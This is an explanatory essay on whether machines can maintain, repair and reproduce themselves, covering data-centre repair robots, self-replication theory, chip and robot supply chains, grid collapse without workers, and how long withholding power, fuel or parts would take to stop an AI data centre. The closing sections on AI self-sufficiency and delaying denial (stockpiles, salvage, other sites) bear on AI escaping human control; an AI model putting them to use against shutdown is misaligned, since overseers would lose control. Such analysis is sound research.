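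Changing a battery is harder, because the robot has to remove part of its own power supply and fit another. Walker S2, a humanoid made by the Chinese company UBTECH, does this with both arms at a swapping station. The swap takes up to three minutes, and the robot's software selects swapping or charging based on how urgent its work is. A backup battery keeps the robot on during the swap (Robotics & Automation News, 2025).

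A humanoid robot that runs for two hours per battery and swaps batteries in three minutes can work about 23.4 hours a day, not counting the walk to the station. If it had to recharge for an hour instead, it could work only 16 hours a day.

The three-minute figure comes from UBTECH, which does not say how often a swap fails. Pilot projects at the carmakers Nio, BYD and Zeekr used earlier Walker models, so they are not evidence about the S2's battery system. The swap needs two working arms, so a robot with a broken wrist would probably have to charge instead. Someone must also replace the station's batteries when they wear out.

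### Exchanging a broken part

Factory machines have replaced some of their own worn parts for decades. Many computer-controlled milling machines swap a blunt cutter for a fresh one from a rack that technicians refill. Spot-welding robots in car plants press their worn copper tips into a grinder that reshapes them, and some also change the tips.

In 2014, controllers on the ground used Dextre, a two-armed Canadian robot on the International Space Station, to replace a faulty camera on the station's main robotic arm. Dextre handles boxes and fittings that engineers designed to be replaced in orbit, so it rarely has to deal with an awkward screw or a loose cable.

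A group at Columbia University has tried to make a whole robot out of exchangeable parts. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) call a robot's growth or repair "metabolism" if the robot receives only energy and robot parts from outside, and physical help only from robots made of the same parts. Their robots are made of Truss Links, 280-gram bars that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each link contains two motors, batteries, a small computer with Wi-Fi, and a magnet at each end that can grip other links from many angles.

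In the main experiment, six links joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star. These combined into a flat shape with a tail, which crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it at least 66.5% faster down a gentle slope.

The team also tested a repair. A tetrahedron with a walking stick attached itself to a spare link, and the old stick then released its magnets and rolled away. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the spare and walked off with it. This took just over six minutes. Truss Links release themselves when their batteries run low, but in this test the team triggered the release, and the old link was not broken.

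A person at a keyboard controlled the links in all the physical experiments, either moving them individually or starting pre-programmed movements. The team made 37 attempts to fold the tetrahedron while it adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls, and first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In another test, one robot lifted links from above to help them form a tetrahedron, and three of the last ten attempts worked. In Columbia Engineering's announcement, Wyder says that truly autonomous robots must think for themselves and "physically sustain themselves". The experiments demonstrate part of the physical ability, with a person making the decisions.

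The magnetic connections between links are also weak. Pulling two magnets apart takes about 13.7 newtons, roughly the weight of five links. A robot's weight grows in proportion to its number of links, but the strength of its joints grows more slowly, so larger structures are more likely to come apart. A factory robot would need connectors that hold firmly under load but release when another robot needs to remove a part. People built the links from bought components costing more than $200 per link, so the experiment does not show how robots could get new links without human help.

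### Microsoft's repair robots

Data centres are a promising place for robotic repair, because they contain thousands of similar machines in a clean, level building.

Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a paper from Microsoft Research, adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
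| 0: No automation | No repair work | Carry out every task by hand |
| 1: Operator assistance | Help with a task | Operate the devices |
| 2: Partial automation | Carry out specialized tasks | Supervise or control the robots remotely |
| 3: High automation | Carry out whole tasks from start to finish | Provide limited supervision |
| 4: Full automation | Carry out every repair | Oversee the site without having to enter the halls |

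The team started with network links, which fail often. At each end of a long optical link is a transceiver, a small plug-in device that converts between electrical signals and light. When a link fails or keeps cutting out, technicians usually try these remedies in order:

1. Reseat the transceiver, which means pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This restarts it and can improve a corroded electrical contact.
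2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre, because a speck of dirt can block the light.
3. Replace the transceivers and eventually the cable.
4. Replace the larger piece of network equipment that the link plugs into.

A technician following this procedure can try the easiest remedy without knowing why a link failed, which makes the first steps suitable for a robot.

Microsoft built one robot for reseating transceivers and another for cleaning. The reseating robot uses cameras to find the right socket among the cables. Its narrow gripper slides between the cables, gently pushes them apart and pulls only on the transceiver. Moving a cable can disturb the link it carries, so a careless repair can cause new faults nearby.

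The cleaning robot takes a transceiver with its cable attached, either from a technician or from the reseating robot. It separates the two, photographs the ends, cleans whatever fails inspection and puts them back together. The job takes a few minutes. Inspecting an eight-fibre cable takes less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If the robot can't confirm that the parts are clean, it calls for a person. Hong and colleagues say the robots could also carry spare transceivers, but the team was not yet working on laying new cables.

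Hong and colleagues were exploring robots between levels 2 and 3. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Research details early stage modular robotics for data centers* describes both machines as prototypes. In another experiment, Microsoft used one robot arm to move cables aside while a second plugged in a transceiver.

The team hopes to cut repair times from hours or days to minutes. How far the average falls depends mainly on how many faults the robots can handle. Suppose every fault now waits 48 hours for a technician, and robots could fix 60% of them in ten minutes:

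- the robots' share adds 0.6 × 10 minutes = 6 minutes to the average
- the technicians' share adds 0.4 × 48 hours = 19.2 hours
- the average repair takes about 19.3 hours

Making the robots faster would hardly change the average, but raising their share of repairs to 90% would cut it to about five hours. Technicians would then have fewer jobs and might also arrive sooner.

Hong and colleagues expect levels 3 and 4 to be easier once level 2 works, but the experience of self-driving cars suggests otherwise. By the mid-2010s, carmakers were selling systems that steered under a driver's supervision, yet Waymo's driverless taxis still needed remote workers in 2025. Level 4 requires robots to handle every repair, including rare ones they get little chance to practice.

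Cheap robotic labour could also make preventive work worthwhile. If reseating had fixed several links on one switch, for example, a robot could reseat the rest during a quiet period. This might prevent failures, but it would also disturb working links, so an operator would need to compare treated and untreated switches before making it routine.

### Meta's trials in working data centres

Meta has tested this kind of work in data centres it uses. WIRED described the trials in 2026 after interviewing current and former workers. The details here come from summaries of its investigation in TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), tbreak and TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*.

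| Machine | Task | Place | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Swapping network cables | Altoona, Iowa | On trial since June 2025 |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | Switching servers off and on | Not given | On trial |
| ABB machines | Reseating components | New Albany, Ohio | On trial |
| Finger-like device | Pressing power buttons on small computers | Not given | In use |
| Self-driving tug | Moving server racks | Several sites | In use |
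| Wheeled inventory robot | Tracking equipment | Several sites | In use, and on trial for spotting failures |

The machines in regular use move things, record them or press a button. Those that handle cables and components are still being tested. The Watney robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision, which puts them at about level 2 on Microsoft's scale.

The camera on Meta's inventory robot records only shades of grey, so it can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, and people still have to do some of the checks. A colour camera could solve this, as could a server that reported the same information over the network.

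The inventory robots also have trouble with corners and with cables on the floor. Some of Meta's machines need people to open doors for them or move them between buildings, and they are unavailable while they recharge. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots cannot do the intensive cabling Nvidia's GB300 systems require. These systems are for AI, so some of the equipment Meta most needs to keep running is also the hardest for its robots to service.

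One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles, but Meta has not confirmed this. The company says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands a year. Helen Oleynikova, chief executive of Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

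Earlier projects are another reason for caution. The data-centre company Switch announced its own robots in 2020, then removed references to them from its website, according to Data Center Dynamics' *NTT Communications working on data center robot*. Another operator, Novva, uses Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots for surveillance and security rather than repairs.

### Better hands or simpler equipment?

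A robot with humanlike hands could, in principle, use the same tools and reach the same parts as a technician. Hong and colleagues doubt that this is the best approach for data centres, because human hands are poorly suited to the job. Technicians sometimes pull on a cable because they can't get a finger to the transceiver. Racks can also be 52 units (about 2.3 metres) high, and even skilled people find it hard to lift heavy equipment in and out at that height. The team prefers small robots with grippers made for particular tasks.

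Equipment can also be redesigned to suit robots. Robotic tape libraries have fetched and loaded data cartridges for decades, because the cartridges, shelves and robot were all made to fit together. Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center?* describes a similar system at Facebook in 2015, in which each rack of Blu-ray discs had its own retrieval robot. These robots don't need humanlike hands because every object they handle has a known shape.

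The Japanese company SoftBank wants to bring the same simplicity to servers. SoftBank (2025) developed a rack without power or network cables, because dense cabling made it difficult for robots to identify and handle equipment. In the process that SoftBank's *Inside Look* (2025) describes, one robot brings a server to the rack and another lifts it to the right slot, using a camera, a QR code and lasers to find the position. The robot then pushes the server in, and three connections form at the back:

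- metal clips grip a bar that supplies electricity
- an optical connector joins the network
- a coolant connector joins the pipes

All three connect without anyone guiding them by hand, and a floating mount corrects small errors in the robot's aim. SoftBank could not buy such a system ready-made, so it worked with manufacturers to design one. It planned to test the rack and robots at a new data centre in Tomakomai, Hokkaido, due to open by the end of March 2027. The design makes the robot's task much easier, but only the tests can show how often the connections fail in regular use.

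When a robot replaces a whole server, the broken part is also still inside the one it removed. If one of eight GPUs fails, the robot removes the seven good ones too, and someone has to open the server on a workbench. Designers could let robots replace individual GPUs, but this would add connectors, which can also fail.

The main argument for better robot hands is the variety of equipment already in use. Large data centres contain dozens of transceiver designs. Their electrical contacts follow a standard, but the end a person grips varies in colour, shape, material and stiffness. Hong and colleagues found that this variety and the density of the cables were their biggest problem, and they want manufacturers to make the designs more uniform. Until manufacturers do, a robot that can handle only new equipment will leave much of the work to people.

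SoftBank has an adapter that lets its rack hold ordinary 19-inch servers. Robots can sometimes use a feature that old machines happen to share. In 2020 the robotic spacecraft Mission Extension Vehicle-1 docked with Intelsat 901, an 18-year-old satellite that was running low on fuel, and took over its steering. The satellite wasn't designed for docking, so the spacecraft held on to the satellite's engine nozzle, which many satellites of its type have.

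How much the old equipment matters depends on how quickly owners replace it. A company that replaces a sixth of its racks each year could have robot-friendly racks throughout its data centres in six years. If it replaces its electrical transformers over 40 years, only 15% of them would be new by then. So redesigning the equipment is probably the better approach for servers, while robot hands that can cope with unfamiliar objects would be more useful for buildings, power equipment and other things that last for decades.

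### Faults that nobody planned for

Some repairs go wrong in ways that no procedure covers. In 2009 the astronaut Michael Massimino was repairing a Hubble Space Telescope instrument that was never meant to be opened in orbit. NASA had made special tools for removing more than a hundred tiny screws. But Massimino first had to remove a handrail, and one of its bolts had a stripped head. Engineers on the ground tried breaking off a similar handrail to see whether it was safe. Massimino then snapped off the handrail by hand and completed the repair.

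A robot that had to do this alone would need to notice that its tool was slipping on the bolt, understand that the handrail was only in the way, and judge how much force would break it without harming the telescope. Each step is difficult even if the robot has excellent hands, and a wrong guess could turn a small fault into a large one.

The robots at Microsoft and Meta avoid most of this difficulty by doing a limited set of tasks. When cleaning fails, a technician takes over, so Microsoft's robot does not need to find another fix. The damaged walking robots responded to unexpected faults by finding new gaits, but they did not repair the broken leg.

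With remote control, a person makes the decisions and a robot does the physical work, as with Dextre. This is useful where people can't go, but it works only if the radio link is good and the delay is short. Someone on Earth steering a repair robot on Mars would wait at least six minutes to see the result of each movement.

### Making the spare part

3D printers can make some spare parts from a digital design. In 2014 a printer on the International Space Station made a plastic cover plate for its own print head, and an astronaut removed it by hand. Railway companies and navies also print some replacement parts, including metal ones that the original manufacturer no longer sells. People choose the design, and for metal parts they usually have to machine the surfaces, check for hidden flaws and fit the part.

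A 3D printer could make the outer shell of a robot's joint fairly easily. The gears are harder to print because their teeth must be strong and precisely shaped. A plastic copy might fit but wear out much sooner. The joint also contains bearings, magnets, copper windings and computer chips, which come from different specialized factories. A robot that could install any of these parts perfectly would still depend on those factories for spares.

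### Who repairs the repair robots?

Repair robots have motors, cameras and cables, so they will break down too. If only one robot services a row of racks, its failure stops all robotic repairs there. Hong and colleagues say they want to avoid turning data-centre technicians into robot technicians.

Two robots that could repair each other would need people to repair them much less often. Suppose they had the same MTBF and repair time as the two pumps in the earlier example, their faults were independent, and each could repair every fault in the other. They would then run for about 51,500 hours on average before both were broken at once. If they could not repair one fault in ten, about one breakdown in ten would have to wait for a person. A bad software update could also disable both robots at once.

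Specialized robots are poorly suited to this kind of mutual repair. A gripper ideal for pulling out a transceiver may be useless for changing the motor in another robot's arm. Hong and colleagues build their small robots from shared parts, which makes them cheaper and easier to maintain, but people still do the maintenance. For robots to take it over, designers would have to make a worn motor as easy for a robot to replace as a transceiver, and include at least one robot strong enough to lift the motor.

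## What would machines need to keep going without people?

Robots that could repair one another would still run out of motors and chips unless other machines made more. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a milestone called self-sufficient AI, in which AI systems and the chips, robots and power supply they run on could survive and multiply if every human died. Nothing like it exists today. A machine can in theory build a copy of itself, but making all the parts is much harder. If people disappeared now, most machines would lose their electricity long before they ran out of spare parts.

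### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

At first sight, a machine that builds its own copy seems impossible. It would have to carry a complete plan of itself, the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann got round this in a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, with a machine that has four components:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a description of it
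- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it
- a controller, which runs the other two in turn
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller

The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description, inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases the machine. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that living cells also use their description twice. Ribosomes follow genetic instructions to build proteins, while other molecules copy the DNA that holds those instructions.

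Neither a constructor nor a copier can reproduce alone. Doubrovinski (2026) notes in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* that a constructor with its own description can build a second constructor, but the second has no description, so it can't build anything. A copier duplicates any description it receives but never builds a machine.

Doubrovinski distinguishes the description from the machine by what the offspring inherit. They inherit changes to the description but not changes to the parent's body, because the constructor builds each new body from the description. This is a great advantage for durability, since a robot with worn gears could build a robot with new ones, as long as the wear had not made its work inaccurate. However, an error in the description would reach every later generation.

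### Assembling parts and making them

Von Neumann imagined his self-reproducing machine in a reservoir where all the parts it needed floated in large numbers. He thought that about a dozen kinds of parts would be enough. The more complicated the supplied parts are, the less impressive the copying is. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives an extreme case, in which a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

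Today's self-copying robots also rely on complicated supplied parts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Budding*, built robots from identical modules, each with two motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets. A person steered a five-module robot until it had picked up five spare modules. These folded into a second robot, which broke away and could move on its own. The team also did this with a three-module robot. They report one success with each shape and have not yet tested whether the new robots can produce a third generation.

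Software can copy itself much more easily than a physical machine can, because a computer provides almost everything it needs. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a software agent that has its own constructor, copier and controller and can produce working descendants. The host computer supplies the processing, storage and network connection, so the agent doesn't have to make chips.

Factories have used robots to make robots for decades, but none has done so with neither people nor parts from other companies. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company FANUC planned to open near Lake Yamanaka in late 1980. It was expected to make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with only 100 staff. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, write that factories where robots construct other robots have never existed, which is too strong if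 it includes plants like FANUC's.

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon, and its robots would spend a year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would then dig up soil, a chemical plant would extract useful elements, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

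The group assumed the factory would produce its own mass in new equipment every year. If each copy did the same, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. NASA describes the figures as crude estimates and the design as a proof of principle.

Much of the study concerns closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can supply from within. Closing a gap can open new ones. If the factory can't make ball bearings, it needs a bearing grinder, and the grinder contains parts that the factory may not be able to make either. The study group argued that this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part to make it. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds:

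- if each requires an average of 0.5 new kinds, the list grows to 1,000/(1 − 0.5) = 2,000
- if each requires 0.9, it grows to 10,000
- if each requires 1 or more, it never ends

The list of machines needed to make other machines is finite, since the world economy's existing machines and workers make all the machines there are. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the size of the smallest self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and later designs have not settled the question.

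The group also calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to get its chemical elements. For every kilogram of product, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of what was needed. Getting all of it would take far more, especially for products that contain many elements:

| What the factory makes | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram for full closure |
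|---|---|---|
| Simplified lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Typical mix of non-fuel materials used in the US | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Broader mix based on US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

So a self-copying factory should use as few rare elements as possible. But the table covers only elements, not whether the factory can turn them into parts. Lunar soil is about 20% silicon, for example, and the factory would still need to be able to make chips from it.

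### The last few per cent

The 90–96% closure often quoted for such factories comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing that did not involve self-copying, so it is not an estimate for the lunar factory. NASA's group called the missing 4–10% "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples.

At 96% closure by mass, each 1,000-kilogram copy needs 40 kilograms of imports, probably chips and precision parts. Without them, the other 960 kilograms won't work. A stock of 400 kilograms would be enough for ten copies. Even a factory that stopped growing would need imports, because the parts it can't make also wear out. If they lasted ten years on average, each copy would use up 4 kilograms of them a year.

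A surplus of one thing can't make up for a shortage of another. In a space settlement, for example, spare steel can't replace missing motors or electronics, according to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026). The paper predicts that robots will be able to install imported reactors and process equipment well before they can make the active components.

Most later designs therefore import their electronics, at least to begin with. The probe in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) would make much of its own structure but carry circuitry and laser optics from Earth, because the machines that make them are large and complex.

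Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, proposed landing as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines would build cruder ones from local materials and electronics from Earth. Later generations would make circuit boards, then lithography machines, and finally chips. In the basic scenario, this would produce 156 tons of equipment, including 60 humanoid robots.

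Metzger and colleagues agree that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure. But they calculate that if lunar industry kept growing, within a few decades it would need so many chips that launching even the chips alone would cost too much. Their estimate leaves out the cost of developing the technology and operating the robots from Earth. They also assume that after a couple of decades of progress, robots will be able to build lithography machines as easily as people do. Building those machines is one of the hardest parts of the problem.

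Another approach is to simplify the machines. Ellery (2016) explains in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that full closure means making every part and every tool used to make the parts. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that materials from the Moon and asteroids together would be enough, and that closure favours simple designs over sophisticated ones. A robot with heavier motors and older kinds of chips would perform worse but be easier to copy.

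### How much labour would a robot fleet need?

Even if robots could make every part, they might not work fast enough to replace themselves. A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows what this depends on. Suppose that:

- each hour of robot work requires r hours of robot labour for repairs
- building a robot takes b hours of robot labour, including mining and making the parts
- a robot works for L hours before it is beyond repair

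Over its life, a robot contributes L hours of work. Repairs use up rL hours and building its replacement takes b, so the fleet can sustain itself only if rL + b is less than L. Dividing by L gives the condition:

r + b/L < 1

Agility's plan for its Digit robots implies an L of nearly 20,000 hours. Price is the only guide to b. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the cost of the best humanoids at about $100,000. If all of that ultimately paid for labour, it would buy 2,000 hours at $50 an hour or 10,000 hours at $10 an hour, so b is very uncertain. The value of r here is a guess.

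| Fleet | r | b | L | r + b/L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived robots | 0.1 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 | Wide surplus |
| Short-lived robots | 0.1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.1 | The fleet shrinks |
| Long-lived robots that take five times as long over every job | 0.5 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1.0 | No surplus |

Durability explains the difference between the first two fleets. The third shows that slow work can cancel out the benefit of a long life. The surplus also has to cover all the other work that keeps the robots going, such as running power stations and repairing the robots' control computers.

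If the first fleet worked around the clock and spent all its spare time building robots, it would double in about 72 days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a doubling time of months plausible. But the 72-day estimate assumes that the mines and factories for every part already exist and can expand just as quickly. Spare labour is necessary but not sufficient, since a fleet with plenty of it would still stop growing if it couldn't get one kind of chip it needed.

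### Where an AI chip comes from

An AI chip passes through several countries, and at many stages only a few companies can do the work:

| Stage | What happens | Chokepoint in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz and silicon | Furnaces turn quartz into silicon, and chemical plants purify it | Very pure quartz for crucibles, mostly from Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
| Wafers | Machines pull a single crystal from molten silicon, slice it and polish the slices | Two Japanese companies make about half the world's supply |
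| Lithography | Light prints the circuit pattern, layer by layer | The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced machines |
| Gases and chemicals | They etch, clean and coat the wafer | Helium, mainly from the US and Qatar; light-sensitive coatings, mainly from Japan |
| Chip production | A factory repeats these steps for about three months | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips |
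| Memory and packaging | Machines join the processor to stacks of memory | Three companies make nearly all the memory; TSMC does much of the packaging |
| Power equipment | Transformers and switchgear bring electricity to the data centre | Large transformers often take two to four years to arrive |

Cotra lists mining high-purity quartz to make wafers among the tasks self-sufficient AI might have to do. High-purity quartz is needed mainly for the crucibles that hold the molten silicon, because an impure crucible would contaminate it. The silicon itself can be made from fairly ordinary quartz.

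Lithography is probably the hardest stage to copy. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which they create by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Each machine contains roughly 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers. Making older types of chips doesn't require this light, but those chips do fewer calculations for the same electricity.

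Some chokepoints are less serious than they look. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, two Ukrainian companies supplied about half the neon used in chip-making lasers. Both stopped production, but chip makers drew on stocks, recycled more gas and found other suppliers. Hurricane Helene shut the mines at Spruce Pine in September 2024, and they were working again within weeks. But people did the repairs and found the alternatives, and machines on their own would have to do the same whenever a supply failed.

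Chip factories are among the most automated in the world. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, and software routes each box. But technicians still clean the machines' chambers, replace worn parts and work out why a batch has gone wrong. When TSMC planned three factories in Arizona, it expected to employ about 6,000 people there.

Restarting a chip factory also takes a lot of work. Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, lost power during a winter storm in February 2021. It took about six weeks to get back to normal, even with its full staff and help from suppliers.

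### Where a robot's parts come from

A humanoid's motors use strong magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, often with a little dysprosium to help them withstand heat. Neodymium and dysprosium are rare earths, metals that occur together and are so chemically similar that separating them can take hundreds of steps. Factories then melt the metals into an alloy, grind it to a fine powder, press it in a magnetic field and bake it. China makes more than 90% of these magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of them, and Elon Musk said this was affecting production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

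Gears depend more on precision than on rare materials. Many robot joints use a strain-wave gear, in which a thin steel cup flexes with every turn. The steel must survive millions of these cycles, and the teeth must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre. Japanese companies long dominated this market, though Chinese ones are catching up. Any factory that makes the gears needs grinding machines, which contain precise bearings and screws of their own.

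Battery makers need lithium, graphite and usually nickel or iron phosphate. They coat these materials onto thin metal foil in very dry rooms, because moisture ruins the cells. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion cells and refines nearly all the graphite for them.

Designers could avoid some of these materials. Motors can work without rare-earth magnets, for example, but such motors are usually heavier for the same strength, which puts more load on the joints and drains the battery faster. China comes closest to having a complete supply chain for robots and already ships nearly all the world's humanoids. But the best AI chips still depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, so no country could make both the robots and their most advanced computers from its own resources.

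### What would stop first if all the workers vanished?

The electricity grid would probably fail first. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and automatic controls do most of this balancing by adjusting the output of power stations that are already running. People do much of the remaining work, such as starting extra power stations before the evening peak, repairing faults and rerouting power around broken lines.

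Operators run a large grid so that it can survive the loss of any one major line or generator. After such a loss, they have to adjust the flow of power so that the grid can survive another. North American rules allow them at most 30 minutes to do this when a critical limit has been exceeded. Without operators, the grid would stay weakened until the next fault, which might overload other lines and start a chain of failures.

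The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how quickly a power grid can fail. According to the final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), alarm software at an Ohio power company failed at 2:14 p.m. without its operators realizing. From 3:05 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees and switched off. The wider collapse began at about 4:06 p.m. and was largely over seven minutes later, less than two hours after the alarms failed. It left some 50 million people without power.

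The trees were overgrown and that part of the grid was already under strain, so another grid might last much longer. No one has ever left a large grid unattended to find out. Judging by how its parts work, a few hours to a few days seems likely:

| Equipment | Likely time without workers | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre backup batteries | Minutes | They run flat |
| Coal power station | About 8–24 hours at full power | The bunkers beside the boiler empty, and nobody refills them from the stockpile |
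| Data-centre diesel generators | Usually 12 hours to 3 days | The fuel runs out |
| Large grid | Hours to days | Faults that nobody clears and power stations that nobody starts |
| Hydroelectric station supplying only local users | Weeks, perhaps longer | A fault, or debris blocking the water |
| Solar panels with their own batteries | Months to years | Failed electronics, dirt and ageing batteries |

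Gas power stations usually store no fuel on site, so they would run only while pipelines kept delivering gas. Nuclear reactors have enough fuel for a year or more, but they shut down automatically when the grid collapses. Their fuel still gives off heat after shutdown and needs cooling. American plants typically keep about seven days of diesel for the generators that run the cooling pumps.

Most solar and wind farms would also switch off, even in good weather, because their electronics need a live grid to follow. Restarting the grid would require starting a power station that can start without outside power, then carefully reconnecting one area after another. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, Spain needed about 16 hours to restore its transmission network, even with staff at work and electricity available from France and Morocco.

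Robots would stop soon after their chargers did, most within hours. Chip factories would halt as soon as the power failed. Most AI computers would run until their backup generators ran out of diesel, although some data centres have their own gas turbines and would run for as long as they had gas.

An AI data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could outlast the grid by years, but its hardware would keep failing without technicians to repair it. If it lost 2–5% of its working servers each month, as in the earlier example based on IBM's figures, between 5% and 30% of the original servers would still be working after five years.

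## Can people control machines by withholding power, parts or service?

Machines depend on outside supplies, and anyone who controls a supply can withhold it. This works quickly on a machine that needs the supply constantly and has none stored, but slowly if the owner has fuel, spare parts or other machines to strip. Iran, for example, kept some of its American fighters flying for 46 years under an embargo.

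### How quickly does each kind of denial work?

The power figures below come from industry sources, and the rest are rough estimates based on the cases and calculations in this section.

| What someone withholds | When the machine stops or declines | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | At once, or after 1–30 minutes on batteries | Generators, solar panels |
| Backup fuel | Usually after 1–3 days | Deliveries, switching off part of the load |
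| Permission to run | At once, or when a licence expires | Hacked software |
| Consumables and servicing | Weeks to months | Stockpiles, other technicians |
| Software updates | Months to years | Writing updates independently |
| Spare parts | Months to decades | Salvage, smuggling, copying the parts |
| Replacement chips | Years | Spare servers, resets, salvage |

Batteries in a data centre only have to last until the generators take over. *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* gives battery runtimes of about one minute at some of the largest cloud companies and up to 30 minutes at older critical sites. The trade magazine Mission Critical gives 10 to 15 minutes as the customary runtime, even though generators can be running within 10 seconds.

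Most data centres store enough diesel for about 48 hours, according to Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel*, a company article that argues against relying on diesel. *Diesel vs Gas Generator* gives a range of 24 to 72 hours or more. Enchanted Rock calculates that a 500-megawatt site would burn about 3.3 million litres a day. With 30,000-litre tanker lorries, the site would need about 110 deliveries a day, so blocking the road would soon shut it down. But an operator who switched off three-quarters of the computers could stretch 48 hours of fuel to about eight days.

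The generators themselves can run for much longer. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) quotes an industry standard that forbids any limit on consecutive running hours for generators at highly reliable data centres. Gas generators can run for as long as the pipeline supplies them. Stopping such a site from outside would therefore require cutting off the grid, the diesel deliveries and any gas supply. Someone inside with access to the switches could cut the power to the computers immediately. Neither action would stop copies of the same service running at other sites.

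### How fast would a fleet shrink without replacements?

Suppose an operator can still get electricity but can't repair or replace servers. If 5% of the working servers fail each month, the share still working after t months is 0.95^t, which falls to half after about 14 months. At 2% a month, it takes about 34 months. Both failure rates are the IBM figures given earlier, and the calculation treats every failure as permanent.

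But many faults are temporary or minor. Li and colleagues describe how Huawei sorts chip faults into six levels, from harmless ones that need no action to critical ones that require isolating the chip completely. If resetting the server cleared half of the failures, the fleet would take twice as long to shrink by half.

Stockpiles also delay the effect of withholding parts. With 200 spares for every 1,000 servers, the operator could keep the fleet at full size for four months at the higher failure rate and ten months at the lower one.

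Salvage can help even more, because a server with one broken part still contains many good ones. Suppose the part that fails most often causes a third of all failures, and technicians can move parts freely between servers. They run out of that part first, so the number of working servers falls only a third as fast as it would without salvage.

| Situation | Half gone at 5% a month | Half gone at 2% a month |
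|---|---|---|
| No repairs, spares or resets | 14 months | 34 months |
| Spares equal to 20% of the fleet | 18 months | 44 months |
| Resets clear half of the failures | 27 months | 69 months |
| Technicians salvage parts | 41 months | 103 months |

With all three together, the fleet would take almost nine years to halve even at the higher rate. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so wear in older machines would shorten these times. Salvage also requires skilled workers. Still, withholding new chips is a slow way to stop an AI data centre. The owner would be at a disadvantage sooner if competitors could still buy faster chips.

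### Iran's F-14 fighters

Iran received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution. According to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), the sale included a maintenance package and ten years of spare parts. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

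The CIA assessment *Iran's Air Force* (1984) estimated that 30 of Iran's 76 F-14s were operational in September 1980, and only 10 to 15 of the remaining 70 by mid-1984. F-14 parts were almost impossible to get because only the United States made them, while tyres and seats for Iran's American aircraft were much easier to buy.

Iran's technicians stripped some aircraft to keep others flying. Iran also bought parts on the grey market, often at inflated prices, and hired about 120 foreign technicians to maintain its aircraft. It got parts for its military Boeing 707s and 747s by registering the planes as civilian. At the end of 1983, CIA analysts were surprised to find that slightly more aircraft were operational than six months earlier. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) suggests that Iran had become better at salvaging parts or was flying more aircraft with faulty equipment.

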